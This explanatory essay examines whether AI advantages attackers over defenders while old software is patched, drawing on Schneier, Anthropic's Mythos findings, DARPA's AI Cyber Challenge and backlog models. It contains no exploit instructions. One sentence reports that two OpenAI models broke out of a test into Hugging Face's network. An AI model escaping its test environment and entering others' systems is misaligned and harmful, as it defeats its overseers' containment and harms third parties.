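# Does AI give cyberattackers a temporary advantage? The transition-period argument about software vulnerabilities

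## What does it mean to say that AI gives attackers a temporary advantage?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner does not allow, such as handing over a file or running a stranger's commands. Until recently, few people had the skill to find the serious ones, but AI systems now find them in large numbers. Many security researchers expect AI to make software safer eventually but more dangerous first, because an attacker can use a flaw the day they find it, while a defender has to write a fix and install it on every machine that runs the faulty program. The transition period, as they call it, starts when AI makes flaws easy to find and ends when people have fixed, replaced or shielded most of the software in use.

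The argument concerns the offense-defense balance, which compares how much attackers must spend to succeed with how much defenders must spend to stop them. Saying that AI gives attackers a temporary advantage means that it lowers attackers' costs sooner than defenders' costs. Most attacks may still fail during that time, and defenders may also gain a good deal from AI.

### The life of one flaw

Copy Fail, a flaw in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, became public in April 2026. It had been there since 2017 and let anyone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. Taeyang Lee of the security firm Theori found it with an AI-assisted scanning tool, according to *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), a page on an online tracker of exploited flaws. Until then it was a zero-day, a vulnerability with no fix yet, often because the software's makers do not know of it.

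According to the timeline in security vendor Centripetal's *CVE-2026-31431: Exploitable Kernel Flaw Enables Silent Privilege Escalation* (2026), the Linux security team received a private report of the flaw on March 23, 2026. Patches were under review two days later and went into the main version of the kernel on April 1. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability, but it protects a machine only once someone installs it. The flaw got its CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalog of vulnerabilities, on April 22, and the details were published on April 29. Reporting a flaw privately and publishing it only after a fix or a set time is called coordinated disclosure.

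Once Copy Fail became public, it was an N-day, a publicly known vulnerability that usually has a fix but is still present on machines nobody has updated. UCLA warned in *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) that an exploit, a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, was online within a day of publication. On May 1 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which covers flaws with evidence of use in real attacks.

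The flaw had been in the code for about nine years, and writing the patch took nine days. After that, protection depended on how quickly a great many administrators updated their machines. AI can help anyone who searches for flaws find them sooner, but it does much less to speed up the installation of patches. Legacy code, meaning old software still in use, may never be patched, because often no one is assigned to maintain it or there is no practical way to update it.

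### The argument in four premises

The case for a dangerous transition comes down to this:

1. AI makes it cheaper to find and exploit flaws, for attackers and defenders alike.
2. AI speeds up the fixing of flaws, and the installing of fixes, by less.
3. New code that developers check with AI before release has fewer flaws.
4. Danger therefore rises while old code remains in use, and falls as people fix, replace or shield it.

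There is little doubt that AI is lowering the cost of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described how a model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic, turned a known Linux flaw into an exploit that gave full control of the machine. The work took half a day and cost under $1,000, whereas a skilled researcher has historically needed days or weeks. Defenders can buy the same search at the same price, but they get less use out of the results. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier pointed out that attackers can try one discovery on many targets at once, while fixing a common flaw often takes cooperation among all the vendors and platforms involved.

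Whether fixing lags behind finding depends mostly on institutions, though part of the problem is technical. Schneier is less confident that AI will patch flaws as easily as it finds them, since a patch needs broader testing and a fuller understanding of the program. The rest depends on who is responsible for fixing flaws and who pays for it. Large organizations delay updates to test them, because an update can break the systems they depend on. Many makers of connected devices have no security team to write patches. Vendors also control the timing of patches through their license agreements, so a customer whose own AI has found a flaw and written a good fix may not be free to install it. Schneier considers that last obstacle a policy problem that a better model would not solve.

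The claim about new code is again technical, but it rests on an economic assumption. Schneier (2018), in *Machine Learning Will Transform How We Detect Software Vulnerabilities*, blamed the abundance of flaws on a market that rewards fast and cheap software over good software. Automatic checking changes this only if developers get it almost for free as part of the tools they already use, as Schneier expected. By July 2026, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he had added that if models keep improving, newer ones will attack the software that older ones wrote. Code that passes every check today would then become legacy code with flaws that newer models might find. In that case, the danger falls only if flaws become scarce faster than the tools for finding them improve, or if developers keep rechecking software they have already shipped.

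The economist Robin Hanson reached the same conclusion with a shorter argument in *The Coming Hackastrophe*, a 2026 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. Security experts had told Hanson that it is much easier to find and use holes in insecure systems than to patch them, so he foresaw a period, perhaps of a few years, when anyone could cheaply hack most software. He expected customers and firms to respond by giving up many programs and features, and that loss would be part of the damage. A reader objected that defenders can also watch network traffic and block attacks before they have repaired the code. The objection has force because patching is only one kind of defense, and an argument that ignores the others will overstate how exposed people are.

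### How Schneier's view developed

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (*IEEE Security & Privacy*, March/April 2018), Schneier argued that AI could shift the balance toward defense. He thought attackers had long had the upper hand on the internet because they used fast, tireless computers against defenses that relied on slow, easily bored people. The attackers' advantage would shrink once computers took over the human share of the work. He did not yet mention a difficult transition period before that happened.

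By December of the same year, Schneier was betting on a future in which software vulnerabilities were a thing of the past, but he wrote, "Getting from here to there will be a dangerous ride." His reason was that people would first use the new tools on existing software, including software in connected devices that have no engineers to write patches and no way to install them.

The familiar wording dates from April 2021, when Schneier wrote in *The Coming AI Hackers*, an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center, that "the transition period will be dangerous" because attackers would search code already in use, much of which nobody can patch. He included the idea in his June 2022 keynote at the RSA Conference, a large annual security meeting. According to Infosecurity Magazine's report on the talk, *Schneier Declares AI Hacking Will Favor Defense* (2022), attackers would have the advantage on old code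 and defenders on new code. This is the most compact form of the argument, and it shows that both sides can be ahead at the same time, on different software.

By October 2025 Schneier's tone was darker. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), he and the security specialists Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warned of a possible "singularity event for cyber attackers." They argued that defenders could no longer count on having time to patch after a flaw became known. They also sketched four overlapping phases in which defense might catch up. First, AI would make individual researchers more productive. Organizations would then search for flaws as a routine operation, called VulnOps. Next, companies would build finding and repair into software development itself, to remove flaws before release. In the last phase, the "self-healing network," organizations would find and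 patch flaws in other companies' products without waiting for the vendor. Adkins, Evron and Schneier called all of this speculation. The early phases need little more than good tools, but the last raises questions of liability, compatibility and the right to repair.

Schneier's essay of April 2, 2026 discusses "instant software," programs that an AI writes on demand for one user, who may delete them soon afterwards. Such programs favor defenders, since outsiders usually have no copy to study and any flaws disappear when the program is deleted. For other software, Schneier listed five unknowns, and the argument could be wrong about any of them. He did not know how well AI would find flaws in commercial products whose source code is secret, or how many flaws remain and how subtle they are. He did not know how much better AI would get at writing secure code, or how quickly it could produce reliable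 updates and customers could install them. He also did not know whether defenders could trust their own AI systems, since attackers can manipulate these systems with misleading input, and it is unclear whether anyone will ever solve that problem.

Within the week, on April 7, Carlini and colleagues partly answered one of these questions when they reported that Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could also break into closed-source software. That May, Schneier wrote in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, an essay for *The Guardian*, that finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them. He expected more danger in the short term but thought defenders would eventually have the advantage.

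### Which software stays exposed

An average across all software hides large differences between systems, as Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan point out in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity*, published on April 26, 2026. They sort systems by whether the people in charge can verify a flaw that a tool reports (confirm that it is real and reproduce it) and whether they can patch it.

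Flaws in a phone's web browser are easy to verify and patch, because its developers can test a suspected flaw on a copy of the program and send out an update quickly. Flaws in an industrial controller are relatively easy to verify but hard to patch, because operators rarely update such equipment and sometimes cannot modify it at all. Flaws in a large cloud platform are hard to verify. Thousands of services run in parallel and affect one another, so a tool may report a fault that looks real in the code but that engineers cannot reliably reproduce. Schneier and Raghavan give no example of a system whose flaws are hard both to verify and to patch, though the old, networked banking and airline systems they worry about are likely candidates.

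Schneier and Raghavan advise putting a protective layer around systems that people cannot patch or whose flaws they cannot verify. A refrigerator, thermostat or industrial controller should not communicate freely with the internet, but should sit behind a firewall that tightly restricts which network traffic may pass. In large interconnected systems, each component should have only the access it needs, and engineers should be able to trace what each one does. They acknowledge that these are standard ideas.

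But a firewall is also software. The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues described was a 27-year-old mistake in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls and routers, that let a remote attacker crash the machine. This is why Schneier and Raghavan ask for a firewall that is "constantly updated." Shielding still requires patching, but of one maintained device rather than many that nobody maintains.

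Overall, they think the advantage will go to "the defense eventually, probably," after what may be "a few years of constant hacks." They don't calculate the length of that period, and their estimate is best read as the judgment of experienced people.

### Anthropic's forecast and the fuzzing comparison

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic predict the same course. They published their account on the day the company announced its model Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a program that gave selected companies and open-source developers early access to it. They expect defenders to gain more from such models in the long run, because defenders will use them to fix mistakes before new code ships. But they wrote that "the transitional period will be fraught" and that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if AI companies release their models carelessly.

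Carlini and colleagues cite fuzzing as evidence that defenders will eventually gain the advantage. In fuzzing, researchers test software by feeding it millions of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes, which often point to flaws. When fuzzers first came into large-scale use, people feared that they would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster. Carlini and colleagues say that this did happen, but that fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool, with projects such as OSS-Fuzz devoting large resources to testing important open-source software.

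The comparison with fuzzing is fair for finding flaws but weaker for exploiting them. A fuzzer produces a crash, and a skilled person must still work out whether the crash is useful and build an exploit from it. Mythos Preview did that work too, in some cases for Anthropic engineers with no formal security training. Fuzzing turned out well for defenders, but it left old flaws for the next tool to find. The same paper describes one in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that researchers have fuzzed heavily. A harmless mistake from 2003 became a vulnerability when developers reorganized the code in 2010, and every fuzzer and human reviewer missed it for the next 16 years.

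Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the forecast, because it sells AI models and benefits if customers believe that danger is near and that defenders need the best models to survive it. Schneier suggested that Mythos was too expensive for Anthropic to release widely, and that hinting at its capabilities without proving them was a good way to raise the company's valuation. But he accepted the claim about what such models can do, and he had published much the same forecast in 2018, before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's numbers should therefore be checked, but its commercial interest is a poor reason to dismiss the argument.

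OpenAI, a competitor with the same kind of interest, has its own version of the argument. In *The Defender's Window*, published in August 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, urged organizations to act while AI companies still reserved their strongest hacking capabilities for trusted defenders, since openly available models were only a few months behind. Schneier had already questioned how much such a head start is worth. He noted that when two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the network of the AI company Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to analyze the attack, because their makers had restricted what the models would do in cybersecurity. It used a Chinese model instead.

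## Why might attackers gain first and defenders later?

Schneier and Anthropic's researchers base their forecasts largely on experience. Other researchers have built mathematical models of the argument, and these help show which assumptions make the danger temporary and which make it last.

### More effort on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, concluded that when an attacker and a defender both invest more in a conflict, in some conflicts the extra investment helps the attacker while both are spending little and the defender once both are spending a lot. In a ground war, a defender with few troops leaves gaps in the line, and the attacker can mass its forces at one of them. As both armies grow, the breakthroughs at first get larger. But the front has a fixed length, so a defender with enough troops can eventually hold all of it. In software,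 the gaps are the flaws that attackers find and defenders miss.

Suppose a program has N flaws, attackers find each one with probability p, and defenders find and remove each one with probability q. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula reduces to Np(1 − q), the number of flaws attackers can still use. The table applies it to an imaginary program with 100 flaws, where attackers and defenders are equally good at finding them.

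| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders remove all they find | Usable flaws if defenders remove 60% of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 25 | 35 |
| 90% | 9 | 41 |
| 100% | 0 | 40 |

In the first row, attackers find ten flaws and defenders happen to remove one of the same ten, which leaves nine. Lower rows show both sides finding more flaws as AI tools improve. If defenders remove everything they find, the number of flaws left for attackers peaks at 25 and then falls to zero. If defenders remove only 60% of what they find, the number peaks near 42 and is still 40 when both sides can find every flaw. Better searching cannot eliminate those 40.

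Garfinkel and Dafoe did not consider that second case, because they treated a flaw as harmless once a defender had found it. But their general theory suggests why it can turn out badly. In that theory, offense is sure to give way to defense if several conditions hold together, including that the defender can cover every point and that full coverage of a point stops attacks there. Without these conditions, the shift may still happen, but the theory does not guarantee it. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a defender could cover every point in missile defense, since nobody can surround a ship with a solid wall of interceptors, so larger arsenals on both sides probably favor the attacker throughout. Full coverage does not stop attacks on devices that nobody can patch, because finding a flaw does not remove it.

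Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. When they relaxed the first assumption, defenders did better because the flaws they removed were more often ones that attackers had found. Attackers' and defenders' automated tools might well find the same flaws, so they called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. Their paper therefore supports the idea of a dangerous transition less strongly than its main result suggests.

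### How a backlog builds up

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a single round, so it cannot show how long the danger would last. To add time, suppose old software contains 1,000 flaws, AI finds 500 a year, and people fix 200 a year. After two years, AI has found all the flaws and people have fixed 400, so the backlog peaks at 600. People finish clearing it five years after the search began. Faster searching would not shorten that time. If AI found all 1,000 flaws on the first day, the backlog would start at 1,000 and people would still need five years to clear it.

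Now suppose that new code adds 250 flaws a year and people fix only 200. The backlog would never clear. If people fixed 300 a year, clearing it would take 20 years.

*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, a more detailed model from June 2026, adds two complications to this arithmetic. Overloaded staff get worse at choosing which flaws to fix first, and a break-in on one machine can spread to others that trust it. The paper concludes that finding flaws faster is not enough as a defensive strategy. It also suggests ways to calibrate the model with data from real organizations, which it would need before anyone could use it to predict how many break-ins a given backlog causes. Early figures suggest that repair is the slow step. By May 22, 2026, maintainers had patched 75 of an estimated 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*.

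### Do flaws run out?

The examples above start with a known number of flaws, but Schneier counts the number in real software among the unknowns. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Jackson (2022) approached the problem by looking at how quickly searches stop finding new flaws.

The rate of new discoveries tends to fall in proportion to t^−α, where t is the time spent searching and α describes how quickly the finds become scarce. A search with α above 1 practically stops finding new flaws after a limited number, while one with α below 1 keeps finding more for as long as it runs. Simple fuzzers have an α between 2 and 4, so they find almost nothing new after a few months. As a group, people in a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report flaws, had an α of about 0.4. The figures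 in Lohn and Jackson's technical companion paper imply that such a group would still find a new flaw about every two weeks after ten years.

Lohn and Jackson concluded from this that a tool that only speeds up the search helps defenders, because developers can use it to remove most of the flaws it can find before they release a program. A more creative tool may do more harm than good, because it keeps finding flaws in software that people already use. Current AI systems appear to be creative as well as fast. Mythos Preview found a flaw that fuzzers had missed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video library that was one of the programs behind the fuzzing figures. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that no program has infinitely many flaws, so every search must eventually slow down, but they saw no sign that human searchers were close to that point.

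AI also writes new code, and it repeats its mistakes. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that each model it studied had its own pattern of flaws. Web applications with the same visible features often had the same hidden flaws. The recurrence rate was highest, at 51%, in applications written by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. An attacker who knows which model wrote an application can therefore guess where it is weak without seeing the code, although its developers can test for the same pattern.

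Checkmarx, a company that sells code-security products, commissioned a 2026 study in which 65–75% of the working patches from leading AI agents brought back flaws that people had already found and fixed. One agent rebuilt a feature of Starlette, a web framework, and recreated a flaw from 2023. These results are a reason to doubt that new code will be free of flaws by default. They do not show that AI adds more flaws in total than human programmers would, and the total determines whether a backlog clears.

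### Do attackers find the same flaws?

A backlog harms people only if attackers find the flaws in it. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), the security researcher Eric Rescorla doubted that they usually would. If attackers were unlikely to find a flaw that a defender had found, removing it would do little to prevent attacks. Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 2,600 flaws for *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017). They estimated that two or more parties had independently discovered 12.7% of them, with rates from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. Earlier estimates had ranged from 1% to 9%.

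AI seems to have made it much more common for people to find the same flaw independently. Willy Tarreau, who handles reports on the Linux kernel's security list, said that duplicate reports had never happened before and now arrived daily (quoted in Willison, April 2026). Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds: AI-Detected Bug Reports Make Kernel Security List 'Almost Entirely Unmanageable'* (2026) reports that, according to the kernel's new documentation, several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day. One participant on a security mailing list argued that developers should treat any flaw found by AI as already public. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, supported this argument and reported that independent groups were finding the same flaws during the embargo, when a flaw is supposed to remain private.

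Duplicate reports reveal only the flaws that more than one searcher has found, so controlled tests give a better idea of how much searches overlap. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran an AI scanner twice in each of 24 configurations and found 265 confirmed security flaws in all. The best configuration found 160 of them, and 38 were found with only one model. Repeated runs with the same model did not find exactly the same flaws either. On average, a single run found 68–91% of what its two runs found together.

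*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether ten cheaper models could find real flaws that other AI systems had already discovered. Together, the models found most of these flaws, but no single run came close. Running a model four times instead of once found about 12 to 20 more flaws, and spreading the runs across different models found more still.

Other models have more trouble finding harder flaws again. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the files that contained six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. But the method also matters. In 1998, the security researcher Niels Provos wrote the OpenBSD code in which Mythos Preview found a flaw 27 years later. In *The Day After the Zero-Days* (2026), he described finding the flaw again with three other models, including one that anyone can download, using software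 that guided them through the search in fixed steps.

An attacker who pays for many runs with several models can therefore expect to find many of the flaws in a defender's backlog, and a few that the defender missed. This overlap helps defenders only if they fix the flaws they find. If both sides in the first example found the same flaws and defenders removed them all, attackers would never have a usable flaw. If defenders removed only 60%, attackers would have 20 usable flaws instead of 35 when each side had found half the flaws, but they would still have 40 when each side had found them all.

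### The race after disclosure

Publishing a patch for a flaw also helps attackers find it. They can compare the patched program with the old version, and the changes show where the flaw was. This makes it easier to attack anyone who has not yet installed the patch. Open-source projects can reveal a flaw even sooner, because their code is public. The fix for Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel, was in the kernel's main version for four weeks before the details came out.

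A patch may also draw attention to similar mistakes nearby. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes how Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software. Days later, Chinese state hackers began attacks based on a similar flaw that was still unpatched. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that they learned of the second flaw from the patch.

Lohn and Jackson simulated the race between patching and exploitation after a flaw is disclosed, using historical data on how long people take to write patches, install them and write exploits. About half of flaws had an exploit within 50 days, while after 100 days only about half of machines had the patch for a typical flaw. The simulation assumed that the three delays are independent of one another and that attackers can spread a finished exploit instantly. A machine counts as exposed if it lacks the patch and an exploit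 exists. On average, the share of machines exposed to a flaw peaks at 41% after 55 days and falls to 8.5% after a year.

They then changed the delays to represent better technology. Their equations give approximately these results for day 100:

| Scenario | Machines exposed at day 100 |
|---|---|
| Historical delays | 38% |
| Instant patch writing | 31% |
| Instant exploit writing | 60% |
| Instant patch and exploit writing | 50% |
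| Patch installation five times faster | 10% |
| Instant writing of both, and installation five times faster | 3% |

If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, about 30% more machines would be exposed at day 100 than with the historical delays. Attackers could use the exploits immediately, but administrators would still install patches at the old pace. Many administrators delay updates to test them, so improving patch testing could help security more than speeding up patch writing.

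According to the equations in the CSET report, installing patches five times faster would reduce exposure at day 100 from about 38% to 10%. Peak exposure would fall by about 25%. Lohn and Jackson write that exposure at day 100 would fall "by 400 percent," but they probably meant roughly fourfold, since a reduction can't exceed 100%.

These figures apply to the roughly one in five flaws that become public before a patch exists. The rest already have a patch at disclosure, so writing patches faster would not help after that point, but instant exploits would still raise exposure at day 100 from about 31% to 50%. The simulation also omits attacks before disclosure, and exposure does not always lead to a successful attack. An intruder who has exploited a flaw usually needs to download more tools, which a network can prevent by blocking unapproved outgoing connections. Provos estimated that this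 control, together with hardware login keys and allowing only approved programs to run, would have impeded about 65% of a set of publicly reported breaches. The speed of exploits and patches is also only part of the balance between attackers and defenders. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, listed 44 ways AI could affect that balance and found no single answer to which side would benefit.

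### When attackers respond

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) describes a game in which a defender invests first and an attacker then decides how much to spend on finding a vulnerability. As the defender gets better at finding flaws, the attacker may search harder to keep up, but gives up once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate passes a threshold. Cheaper AI search raises this threshold, which doubles when the attacker's costs halve. The attacker's effort can therefore rise before it falls, but in the model the chance of a successful attack keeps falling as the defender improves, so greater effort need not mean greater danger. The model assumes a single attacker who weighs costs and benefits exactly, whereas a real flaw may attract many groups.

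*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, October 2026) models how a crowd of attackers gathers around a software flaw. New flaws appear at a steady average rate. Defenders take time to discover each one, then patch them in the order of discovery. Attackers who know about a flaw draw in others, and each attacker leaves after exploiting it. The expected number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the crowd's growth rate is lower than both the defenders' discovery rate and their spare patching capacity, which is the rate at which they can patch minus the rate at which new flaws appear.

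In the paper's numerical example, the crowd of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, defenders discover flaws at 0.25, and their spare patching capacity is 0.20. Each flaw is then attacked 34 times on average. Cosandal and colleagues next suppose that AI doubles the rates at which attackers find a flaw and attract others, and the rates at which defenders discover and patch flaws. Spare patching capacity rises to 1.20, but discovery reaches only 0.50 while the crowd's growth rate rises to 0.55. Discovery is now the limiting step, and because it is slower than the crowd's growth, the expected number of attacks per flaw is unbounded. Most flaws would still be attacked a limited number of times, but a few would stay undiscovered long enough to push the average up without limit.

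This result depends on what the AI speeds up. Cosandal and colleagues held constant the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and moves on, to isolate the other effects. If that rate doubled too, the crowd would grow at 0.30, and by their formula the average would fall from 34 attacks to about 7. Equal improvement on both sides can therefore make things much worse or better. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), an earlier paper with some of the same authors, also found that equal acceleration can increase successful attacks, so the possibility does not rest on one numerical example.

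The crowd cannot grow forever, because the number of attackers and machines is limited. Cosandal and colleagues also tried a version in which interest in a flaw fades after its discovery, and in that version the expected number of attacks stays finite. In both versions, defenders patch flaws in the order they find them, whereas a real security team would patch the most dangerous ones first. The model may be too optimistic about repair times, though. Very long repairs are rare in the model, but the earlier paper found that they are fairly common in real data, and a flaw that stays open for years gives a crowd the most time to gather.

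## Are flaws found by AI being fixed as fast as they are found?

They are not. AI can draft a patch in under an hour, but a person still has to check it, a maintainer has to accept and release it, and every organization that runs the program has to install it.

### Writing the patch

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to automate the whole process of finding and fixing flaws with its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ran from 2023 to 2025. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how the contest worked from the organizers' records and the finalists' code. Many of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

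The organizers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including the download tool curl and the network analyzer Wireshark. They wrote most of them by hand, modeled on old flaws, so that the AI systems could not recall the answers from their training data. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. A system earned up to two points for proving that a flaw was real, for example with an input that crashed the program. It earned up to six for a patch that removed the flaw and kept the program working. Late answers earned less, and teams with many wrong answers lost points.

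DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists found 54 of the flaws planted in 54 million lines of code (86%) and patched 43 (68%). DARPA first announced 77% and 61% because it thought there were 70 planted flaws, and later corrected the total. The slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* label the earlier figures as aggregate results, so a flaw counted if any of the seven systems found it. An update to the International AI Safety Report instead credited those figures to one system.

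The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A task means any successful submission, including a proof that a flaw existed or a verdict on someone else's bug report. The seven teams spent about $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. A single system would probably cost less per fix, since several teams often solved the same problem.

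A patch that passes its tests can still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave the same 63 flaws to two simpler AI agents, both running a Claude model from early 2025, along with inputs that triggered each flaw. Using the model cost about $340, and checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks. Reviewers judged the fix wrong for 38% of the flaws where one agent's patch had passed every automatic test, and for 46% with the other agent. One patch stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colors at their edges. Others put a limit on an endless loop without correcting the mistake that caused it. Newer models probably make fewer such errors, but a maintainer who can't tell which patches are wrong still has to check them all.

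Finding and fixing flaws was also easier in the contest than it is in practice. A standard fuzzer could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and the organizers supplied the tools for building and testing each program. A patch counted once it passed the organizers' checks, so teams didn't have to persuade maintainers to accept their work. Finding 86% of planted flaws also doesn't mean that a system would find 86% of real ones, because nobody knows how many real flaws a program has.

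The systems also found some real flaws. DARPA announced 18, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12. That is 48%, whereas the systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found. This suggests that real flaws are harder to fix, though the numbers are small.

All seven teams agreed to make their systems open source, and DARPA offered further prize money for using them on important programs. Cybersecurity Dive reported that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 more flaws in over 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. Theori, the firm whose researcher found Copy Fail, came third in the contest and now sells its system.

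### Getting the patch accepted

Project Glasswing gives defenders access first. Anthropic kept its Mythos Preview model from the public and offered it to about 50 partners whose software many others depend on, so that they could fix flaws in it before attackers had a similar model. Within about a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the update in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). There is no public record of how many they have fixed.

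There is a record for open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. On November 2, 2026, the dashboard published by Anthropic (2026) gave these totals:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
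| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The rows do not form a simple sequence, because the security firms had reviewed only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, in some cases at their request. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws have not yet been reported because it and the firms lack the capacity.

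The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed is widening. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis for the security firm VulnCheck, reports that the dashboard showed 26,153 suspected flaws and 421 patches in late August. Over the next ten weeks or so, Anthropic added about 11,800 suspected flaws and maintainers added 208 patches. Some suspected flaws will turn out to be false or trivial, but the outside firms have confirmed 94% of those they reviewed. At the pace of those ten weeks, maintainers would need about four years to patch everything already reported to them.

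In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched so few of the flaws it reported. Most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before a flaw is made public. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably undercounting patches. And maintainers were overloaded; several said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports to give them more time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

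The 90-day window explains less of the backlog now than it did then. In late August, Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings listed about 2,300 flaws as reported or fixed, so more than half of the 5,087 reports made by November may have been less than 90 days old. But even if all 629 patches were for the older reports, maintainers would have fixed only about 27% of them.

Staffing affects how quickly flaws are fixed. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of the browser while testing Mythos Preview. The maintainers of all 680 projects on Anthropic's dashboard have together fixed little more than twice that number. Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla employs engineers who know the code and can release a fix without waiting for anyone else. Companies have also been quick to fix their own code. Anthropic says its customers patched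 over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. It says open-source projects are slower largely because they usually depend on volunteers.

Most of these numbers come from Anthropic, and not everyone trusts them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He wrote on June 8 that there was "something fishy about the data" and criticized Anthropic for asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic says it withholds the details because they would help attackers while the flaws are unfixed. It now publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each finding in its ledger, so that outsiders can later check that the details it releases match the original record.

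Garrity found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws and the ledger 202. The ledger also had more withdrawn entries (245) than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt how many of the findings were real. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) partly addresses that doubt. An entry may be withdrawn because someone edited its details and gave it a new entry, and the "true positive" rate includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. The notes do not explain why the two patch counts differed. Three totals, including the number of reports, fell in November because Anthropic had found that many reported flaws were duplicates of its own other findings, so some maintainers had presumably spent time on the same flaw twice.

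Claude also seems to exaggerate how serious flaws are. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. According to Anthropic, by May people had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and they agreed with that rating for 62%. Only one of the five reports the curl project received was a real vulnerability. Three were false and one was an ordinary bug.

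If Claude overrates flaws this often, the backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests. But it still creates as much work for maintainers, because they have to investigate a report before they know the flaw is minor.

### Getting the patch installed

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it. The best evidence on installation comes from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. According to the news site CyberScoop, Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations and found that in 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, which should be among the first to be fixed. That was down from 38% a year earlier, and the median time to fully fix one of these flaws rose from 32 days to 43.

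The typical organization also had more of these flaws to fix, 16 instead of 11, as CISO Platform noted. Multiplying each number by the share fixed gives about four flaws fixed in each year. This estimate is rough because it combines a median with an overall share, but it suggests that organizations patched about as much as before while the amount of work grew. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, similarly concluded that defenders were working harder than ever and still falling behind. That analysis used over a billion repair records that the security firm Qualys supplied to Verizon.

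AI is probably not the main cause of this decline. Verizon (2026) pointed out that its data are from 2025, before the latest models. The flaws that Mythos Preview and its successors have found since then add to a backlog that was already growing.

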